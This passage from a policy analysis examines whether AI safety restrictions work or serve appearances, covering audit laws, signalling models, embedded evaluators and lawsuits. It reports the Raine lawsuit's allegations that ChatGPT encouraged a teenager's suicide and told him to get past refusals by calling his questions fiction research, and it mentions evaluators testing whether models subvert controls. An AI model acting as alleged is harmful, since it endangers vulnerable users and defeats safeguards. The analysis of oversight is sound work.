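The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by publishing no audit. The law applies only if the software's score determines the decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own process meets that test. Two employers could use identical software and only one be covered. Others may have used no such software, or commissioned an audit and kept it private to limit their legal risk. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

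An employer with a bad audit has good reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. That is below the 0.8 that American employment lawyers use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination, so publishing the audit would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps the tools were fair, or perhaps employers with worse results did not publish them, and we can't tell which from the published audits alone.

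Later checks did not find much improvement. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

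Local Law 144 is a poor example of employers adopting restrictions for show, because most of them didn't visibly comply. Meyer and Rowan's employer hangs the No Smoking sign because an inspector or a court would notice if it were missing, but hardly anyone could notice a missing audit under Local Law 144. The city kept no central register of audits and relied on complaints, and job seekers can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published. If anyone gained from appearances, it was arguably the city, which had little power to enforce the law but could point to it as a world first.

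### The surgical checklist

Medicine offers a clearer test, because hospitals record deaths. A surgical safety checklist makes the team pause to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced one, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

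Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported near-universal use. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after 101 of these hospitals adopted it, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. The results were compatible with anything from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. The checklist may have helped a little in Ontario, but much less than in the earlier study, where it seemed to halve deaths.

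Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that many surgical teams probably hadn't actually used the checklist. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still scrubbing in. That would be a clear case of decoupling between policy and practice, and the public compliance statistic would hide it.

But there are other possible explanations. Ontario's death rate started at less than half that of the eight hospitals, which left fewer deaths to prevent. Neither study had a comparison group, so some of the large fall reported in 2009 may have come from other improvements or from the extra attention of being in a study. The safest conclusion is that reported adoption can be nearly total while the benefit is much smaller than the original evidence suggested. Similarly, an AI company that reports running a filter on all its traffic has provided a usage figure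 like Ontario's, and it still needs to measure how many harmful failures occur.

### Measures adopted for show can still work

Defenders of restrictions can accept much of this and still think the measures prevent harm. A No Smoking sign that an employer puts up to satisfy an insurer will stop some people from smoking. A filter blocks the same requests whether its owner installed it out of conscience or on a lawyer's advice. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations, whose formal structures differ from their daily practice, do worse overall. They thought people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and that the confidence this creates is "in no way fraudulent".

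A company's motive for adopting a restriction probably matters more for maintaining it than for installing it. Somebody has to retrain a filter when new jailbreaks appear, try disguised requests on it and check that it is running on every product. Outsiders see little of this work, so a company that cares only about appearances has little reason to pay for it. On this view, a restriction adopted for show might work reasonably well at launch and then slowly get worse.

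Visible structures can also help employees who want real change. A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described working at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. They usually liked this system. Interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists, but acknowledged that a checklist could bring a problem to an expert, who would then talk to the product team.

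Ahlawat and colleagues report that at some companies, the release review began as a voluntary exercise that ethics staff had to beg teams to complete, and became compulsory once senior leaders backed it. Product teams then had to submit test results and risk assessments. Interviewees described leaders who questioned data that looked cherry-picked, and ethics staff who could insist on essential changes before release. In a dispute over a generative AI product, the product team refused to restrict a feature it considered a selling point, but accepted more cautious limits on other parts of the system.

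Regulation gave employees the most leverage. One interviewee said that a single lawyer declaring something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. A rule that a company follows only because it has to can therefore help a junior employee win an argument they could not win on the merits. Public crises had a similar but usually temporary effect.

These levers work on a narrow range of problems. A product manager who worked on fairness told the researchers there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if leaving it alone posed no legal risk to the company in the short or medium term and fixing it would seriously hurt the product. Several others said that legal compliance had displaced work on explaining AI decisions to users or giving them more control. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's practice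 of releasing the most basic version of a product that will do.

The interviews are decent evidence that formal procedures sometimes change products, including those a company adopted under outside pressure. They don't measure whether fewer people were harmed as a result.

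## When a restriction is reliable evidence of care

A company can use the same measure both to take care and to show outsiders that it does. Economists call a visible act a signal if an audience uses it to infer something it cannot observe. A costly signal is one that costs a careless company more than a careful one. If the difference is large enough that only a careful company would find a restriction worth adopting, outsiders can infer care from its adoption. Whether a restriction is good evidence of care therefore depends on how much it would cost a careless company to copy it.

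### Spence's model, with numbers

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how employers could learn anything from a degree when they can't see how productive an applicant is. He supposed that productive people need less effort or money to get an education than others. For some amount of education, the higher wage that follows is then worth it only to productive people. Employers who pay graduates more find that graduates are in fact more productive, so they keep doing it, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

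Suppose that customers and regulators can't tell a careful AI company from a careless one, and that either company would gain 4 units of benefit from being trusted. The careful company would lose 2 units by adopting a demanding restriction, and the careless one would lose 6. Either company would lose 1 unit by adopting a cosmetic version.

| Restriction | Careful company's gain | Careless company's gain | Who adopts it |
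|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Only the careful company |
| Cosmetic | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Both |

If half of all companies are careful, a customer who sees the demanding restriction can be sure the company is careful, but seeing the cosmetic version leaves the chance at 50%. Customers would probably trust companies with the cosmetic version less once they noticed this, but such symbolic compliance could last anyway. If adopting the cosmetic version brought only half as much trust, worth 2, each company would still gain 1 by keeping it, and a company that dropped it might look careless.

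For the signal to work, the value of trust has to lie between the two costs:

cost to a careful company < value of being trusted < cost to a careless company

A costly restriction can still fail to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. If it cost both companies 3, both would adopt it, because trust is worth 4 to them. The signal can also fail if trust becomes more valuable. If a government contract raised the value of trust from 4 to 7, the careless company would also adopt the demanding restriction, despite its cost of 6, and adoption would no longer show which company is careful.

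In Spence's model, education can signal a worker's ability even if it doesn't make the worker more productive. Similarly, if a company spends heavily on a filter that attackers beat within a week, the spending is good evidence that the company cares about safety, but weak evidence that anyone is safer. A cheap filter that every company installs may prevent a lot of harm, but it doesn't help outsiders tell which companies are careful.

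### Why a careless company might pay more

A promise to delay any model that fails a safety test costs a company little revenue if it expects its models to pass, but a lot if it has skipped the safety work. A company that already keeps good test records can also open them to an outsider with little extra work, while a careless company would have to create them or reveal that they don't exist.

The risk of exposure can also make a restriction more costly to fake. Suppose the careless company fakes the demanding restriction for 1, and loses 20 if the public finds out. With a 25% chance of exposure, faking costs 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6, as in the table. With a 10% chance it costs only 3, which is less than trust is worth, so the company fakes the restriction. The break-even point is 15%, so auditors can deter faking without catching every fake, provided the public learns about enough of them.

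Restrictions often cost careless companies about as much as careful ones. Any company can publish a page of principles or buy the same filter. A month's delay may cost a careless company no more revenue than it costs a careful one, so any difference in their willingness to delay has to come from how much each minds causing harm. Some costs separate companies by wealth instead of care. A large developer can afford a safety team that a start-up can't, even though the start-up may be more careful.

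### Applying the idea to AI

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this reasoning to everything an AI developer visibly does, including actions it never meant as signals. Among other properties, the paper considers fakeability, or how easy it is to send a signal without having the trait it stands for. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator can hardly fake its agility, but harmless frogs can and do copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. AI ethics principles are more like the frogs' colours, even if their writers were sincere, because that sincerity doesn't bind the company.

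Rosenstock also explains why signals become less reliable over time. Once an audience rewards a measure, companies look for ways to earn the reward without taking the care it was meant to show. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer can also mislead people without saying anything false, for example by publishing only the one safety score on which its model does well. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often companies do this. Rosenstock suggests relying on several kinds of evidence, because a single indicator is easier to game.

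Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), borrowed four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to pause development.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start and can't be recovered, like the price of testing a model before launch.
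- Instalment costs continue into the future. A promise to publish regular risk reports creates them.
- Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the company can earn them back. Research that makes a model easier to understand may later make it cheaper to fix.

The categories show when a careless company could escape the cost of a signal. A company has already borne a sunk cost by the time anyone sees the signal. A company that ties its hands loses nothing until the promise becomes inconvenient, and it may then decide that breaking the promise, though embarrassing, is better than keeping it.

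Markets can also reward care directly, with no signal involved. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Safety training reduces the cost of accidents such as bad legal advice, with diminishing returns. Each agency's cost is

c = a + b / n^β

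where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is the size of the accident cost, β is how quickly training reduces it, and a is what remains with perfect training. If β is 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the accident cost.

In this model, competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The developer may invest too little, because its training benefits every agency and it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

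These results depend on strong assumptions. Only the agencies pay for accidents, although an extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results. The model covers small, frequent errors and leaves out catastrophes. The agencies know how much the developer has invested before they negotiate the fee. A real travel agency usually can't see that, so it has little reason to pay extra for an AI model that is merely described as safe. The developer would then have less incentive to invest than these results suggest, unless it could credibly show how much it had invested.

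### What happened when promises became expensive

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including on outside testing, the security of model weights and the labelling of AI-generated content. Nine more had joined by the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

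Protecting weights against a capable thief is expensive, so a sceptic would predict the low score. But the researchers could score only public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security to potential thieves. An outsider deciding whom to trust therefore can't tell whether a company that scored zero took no measures or just didn't disclose them.

A promise is easier to check when it includes a number. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The promise was meaningful because computing power was scarce and OpenAI's products needed it too. Fortune (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power and had repeatedly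 turned down the team's requests. OpenAI dissolved the team in less than a year.

Two companies also rewrote their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which protections a dangerous model requires. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

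Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It cited slow progress by governments and security requirements that a single company might be unable to meet, as well as the trouble with its capability thresholds. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It promised public safety goals and regular risk reports instead, with outside review in some cases.

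The argument about pausing alone is serious, and a careful company could sincerely accept it, but a careless one could use it too. Both revisions make the promise easier to keep when a rival has moved ahead, which is when keeping the original promise would have been hardest and revealed the most about the company. Outsiders should therefore give less weight to the new versions than to the old ones, whatever the motives for the changes. Anthropic did keep the protections it had found affordable, including the ASL-3 filters, which still turn away some paying customers. This suggests that it will accept moderate costs, but not whether it would accept very large ones.

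### Models held back

Withholding a finished model is a more expensive signal than publishing a policy, because the company gives up sales. Imbrie and colleagues discussed an early case in a CSET report. Anthropic had trained the first Claude by 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, and said it had not wanted to speed up the AI race. The report treated the delay as a credible show of restraint and contrasted it with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The delay gave OpenAI a head start with the public, so it probably cost Anthropic a great deal, although nobody could have known that in 2022.

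In April 2026, Anthropic kept another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Anthropic gave up revenue, but withholding a model as too dangerous to sell also brings good publicity, and a developer short of computing power might have had to ration access anyway. The decision is decent evidence of care, though weaker than the lost sales alone would suggest.

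OpenAI's restraint has been less visible. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. Kolter said that other requests, for information, had also caused delays, and that there had been no pushback. This is useful evidence because OpenAI had not advertised the delays to win customers. But the testimony came in a trial over how OpenAI is governed, where having an active committee helped the company. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long.

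Some restrictions are weak evidence that a company cares about safety. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). Anthropic suspended Fable 5 the same month after the government imposed export controls. A careless company would probably have done the same in either case, since refusing the government has serious consequences for any company.

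### Letting outsiders in

If outsiders could check a company's claims, they could rely less on its promises. Until recently they could check very little. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, felt it necessary to state in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, but they decided which information METR could disclose.

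In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can redact what it considers sensitive.

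OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and Transluce is reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception. METR is studying OpenAI's largest recent training run of one type. Goodfire is examining the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

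The published terms differ in ways that affect how much outsiders can learn:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
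| Further limits on publishing | Some evaluators' findings may rest on evidence the public can't see | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, and the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can therefore learn about a problem in an internal model even if the public can't.

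Other researchers were disappointed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

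Independence is a separate problem from access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before METR's team moved in, argued that METR had too few staff, close social ties to the people it would be checking, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself had disclosed the social ties. The comparison with banks fails here because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Anthropic could end METR's access, although people would notice and it would have to explain itself. The arrangement is therefore a way for Anthropic to tie its hands, with the same weakness as other public promises.

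### What the first embedded assessment revealed

METR published its first results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

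The assessment still told the public things that Anthropic had not. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report, where its central estimate was a factor of just under two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

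An assessor that only lent its name to the company would have had no reason to publish that disagreement. But outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted in the letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

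Redactions weaken a signal by lowering the chance that the public learns of a problem. In the earlier example, a company faked a restriction if its chance of exposure was below 15%. If an assessor has a 30% chance of discovering the fake, but the public hears about only a third of such discoveries, the chance of exposure falls to 10% and the company would fake the restriction. The assessor's right to announce that something is missing helps only if careful companies redact less than careless ones. If both redact most of the evidence for commercial reasons, the public can't use redactions to tell them apart.

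These assessments also cover less than many people might assume. OpenAI's first round concerns models during training and internal use. It may show whether the company's claims about those models are true, but it was not designed to show whether ChatGPT's restrictions protect users from harm. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even within their scope, embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

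### The White House accord

The next outside checks will come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

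All six companies made the same promise, so it can't show which of them are careful, but the terms they negotiate could. A company that lets its auditor publish unfavourable findings, and can't easily dismiss the auditor, takes a risk that a careless company would rather avoid. OpenAI already presents its November programme as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which suggests that the accord requires less than the access Altman had promised in September. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies will have chosen their auditors.

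## What courts, regulators and insurers reward

A court usually examines a restriction years after a company installed it, when someone has been injured and the company's documents are in evidence. Under some parts of American law, courts decide whether the restriction was good enough, which favours measures that work. Other parts give companies credit for policies, audits and warnings they can produce on request, whether or not these prevented any harm. Since 2025, a growing number of plaintiffs and state attorneys general have also used companies' safety claims against them.

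### The Hand formula

The law of negligence expects people and companies to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a sensible actor would take. Judge Learned Hand put this into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the probability, P is the size of that reduction.

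Suppose a restriction costs an AI company $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces the expected loss by 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million. That is more than the restriction costs, so under the Hand formula the company is negligent if it leaves the restriction out. If the restriction cost $3 million, the company could reasonably decline. The calculation should also include the burden on harmless users, which makes it harder to argue that due care requires a filter with many false positives.

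On its face, the formula rewards only restrictions that work, because it never requires a filter that prevents no harm, however little the filter costs. But applying it requires an estimate of how much a restriction reduces the risk, and companies seldom have a good one. Courts also rarely do the calculation explicitly. Judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and juries answer from the evidence presented, much of which the company wrote.

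### When paperwork is cheaper than safety

A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of a safety measure with the damages it expects to pay. Those damages depend on the chance of an accident and on the chance that a jury then finds the company negligent. A file of policies and risk assessments may make a negligence finding less likely without reducing the chance of an accident.

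Take the same $500 million loss, and assume that the company pays all of it if a jury finds it negligent and nothing otherwise. The chances of losing in court are invented for illustration:

| | Nothing | Paperwork only | Effective restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure | $0 | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| Chance of the accident | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of losing in court afterwards | 60% | 40% | 30% |
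| Expected damages | $3 million | $2 million | $0.75 million |
| Total cost to the company | $3 million | $2.1 million | $2.75 million |
| Expected loss to everyone | $5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |

Negligence law gives the company some incentive to adopt the effective restriction, which costs it less than doing nothing. But the paperwork costs the company even less, although it prevents no harm.

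This result depends on how easily documents impress a jury. If the paperwork lowered the chance of losing only to 55%, it would cost the company $2.85 million in total, and the effective restriction would be cheaper. The two options cost the same at 53%. A plaintiff's lawyer who can obtain the company's logs, and an expert who can explain them, therefore help their client and also make paperwork a worse investment for the next company.

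### Doing what everyone else does

A company might also defend a weak restriction by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. Judge Learned Hand limited that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device.

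Courts still treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, and a company that does less than its rivals will struggle to defend itself. But custom isn't conclusive. If every large chatbot responds to talk of suicide with a helpline number, and a better response is available at modest cost, a court can find all the companies negligent. This partly addresses the worry that companies will agree on some cosmetic restriction and use it to avoid liability.

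The limit is harder to apply to chatbots than to tugs. A radio's value to a tug was easy to see after a storm, but a plaintiff who wants to show that the chatbot industry has lagged has to name the missing restriction and show that it would probably have prevented the injury. That is hard to do without studies of which restrictions work, so an industry that never runs those studies makes such claims harder to prove.

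### Legal credit for following a framework

Some state legislatures have passed laws that reward visible precautions. The best-known, Colorado's 2024 AI act, required reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that found and fixed a violation could have defended itself by showing that it followed a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The defence never took effect, because Colorado's legislature postponed the act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027.

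The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids a short list of practices, including developing an AI system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through an internal review while it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

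Under NIST's framework, an organisation works out its risks, measures them and assigns responsibility for them. The framework sets no maximum failure rate, so a company can follow it conscientiously and still run a filter that most attackers beat. A legal defence tied to the framework therefore carries some risk of symbolic compliance. Texas reduces that risk by requiring the company to have found the violation itself, which it can't do with paperwork alone. But the defence probably matters less than it appears to, because the state's act already requires proof of intent, and few AI companies intend their products to hurt anyone.

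In 2025, Utah gave suppliers of mental health chatbots a defence against only one kind of claim, that their chatbot practised therapy without a licence. To use it, a supplier must have written a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. Filing makes the policy visible, and the requirement to follow it gives a court a reason to compare the policy with the company's conduct. A company that files a policy and ignores it loses the defence, and its opponent can use the policy against it.

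### Fixes made after an accident

Companies often add restrictions after somebody has been hurt, and a jury might take a new safeguard as an admission that the old product was unsafe. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep the fear of lawsuits from delaying repairs. Plaintiffs can still use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

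Many of the lawsuits about ChatGPT are in California's state courts, which give weaker protection to companies that add safety measures after an injury. California's rule bars using those measures as evidence of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court declined to extend it to strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product however careful it was. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a dangerous product unchanged, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one.

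OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died sued the company. In a California court, those parents can't use the controls as proof of negligence, but they may be able to use them to argue that the earlier product was defective. This restriction covers only safety changes made after the injury, so the family of a teenager harmed in 2026 can argue that the controls, by then part of the product, were too weak.

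The rule applies whether or not a fix works. A company under public pressure can announce new safeguards within weeks of a tragedy with little fear that a jury will treat them as an admission of fault. This is probably good for safety overall, because some of the fixes will be real, but it also makes cosmetic ones less risky to announce.

### What insurers ask for

An insurer has a better reason than a regulator to care whether restrictions work, because it pays when they fail. If an accident has a 1% chance of costing $500 million, the insurer must charge a premium of at least $5 million to break even. A restriction that halves that chance could cut the premium by up to $2.5 million, which would cover the $2 million restriction in the earlier example without anyone going to court.

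To offer that discount, the insurer has to know that the restriction halves the risk. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference when accidents are this rare, it would need a year of records from roughly 4,700 insured companies with the restriction and as many without it. No insurer has close to that much data for AI, and the systems would change before it could collect enough.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI by the policyholder. An exclusion applies equally to careful and careless businesses, so at most it persuades them to use less AI, not to use it more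 carefully.

Specialist insurers attach conditions to the AI cover they sell. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties its insurance to an audit against its own standard, which includes technical tests as well as internal policies. In theory, such an audit is better than a questionnaire. But until claims come in, the insurer must choose its conditions by judgement, and it may choose those that are easiest to verify.

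A company that claims a safeguard it doesn't have can lose its insurance. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had wrongly stated in its application that it required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, across its systems. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An AI company could lose its cover in the same way after an incident if it wrongly tells its insurer that a person approves every risky action by its agents.

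### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death shows how a restriction can help both sides of a case. Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, helped him plan and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. They later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on such conversations in the year before he died.

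In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had struggled with suicidal thoughts long before he used it. OpenAI also cited his "misuse" of the product. Under its terms, people under 18 needed a parent's consent to use ChatGPT, and no one could use it for self-harm or bypass its protective measures. OpenAI also warned users in the terms not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

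Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's response disturbing. He said the company was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act, and had no explanation for Raine's last hours, when, the family alleges, ChatGPT offered to help write a suicide note. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told Raine he could get past its refusals by presenting his questions as research for a story.

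The hundred referrals show that a restriction triggered, but not that it helped. They are also awkward for OpenAI because they suggest that its system recognised the danger about a hundred times. The flagged messages are awkward for the same reason, since a company that monitors for distress and does little about what it finds has created a record of what it knew. If OpenAI had not monitored at all, the family would have had less to quote but a simpler argument that the company took no care.

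The terms of use are probably a weaker defence than the referrals. In California, a maker generally has to allow for misuse that it could foresee, and a company that writes crisis referrals into its product has foreseen that people in crisis will use it. Misuse may still reduce the damages if a jury assigns Raine part of the blame. The terms also do very little to restrict use, because few teenagers read them and they don't themselves stop a conversation.

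OpenAI's claim that Raine was already at risk concerns causation, the legal question closest to whether a restriction works. His family has to show that ChatGPT's behaviour was a substantial cause of his death, so pointing to a missing safeguard can't help them if the safeguard would have made no difference. The effectiveness of crisis responses is therefore at issue in the case, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT's teenage mode could interest lawyers on either side of later cases.

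Under California product liability law, courts can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A company that advertises its safeguards to parents raises those expectations, and so may raise the standard it has to meet.

Many more cases are pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's courts before adding four more in October 2026. The courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One of the new suits concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, whose father alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced his son that life was suffering (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The suit calls ChatGPT's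 safeguards insufficient, so it accepts that OpenAI had some.

Courts have so far decided little about how much a chatbot's safeguards affect its maker's liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, go ahead, and accepted that the app could be a product for the purposes of her claims. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

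### When the safety claim is the offence

State attorneys general have mostly started from what OpenAI told the public, rather than from one person's injury. State consumer-protection laws generally forbid misleading statements about a product, and often let the attorney general sue without proving that any particular customer was harmed. A company's public assurances about safety can therefore become evidence against it.

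Florida filed the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and its CEO in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page for parents about ChatGPT's parental controls, and the complaint's first numbered paragraph reads in full, "Not so." The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices.

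Ten more states followed in October and November. All ten treat OpenAI's statements about safety as deceptive, though they object to different statements:

| Suits | Statements the states call misleading | Other matters raised |
|---|---|---|
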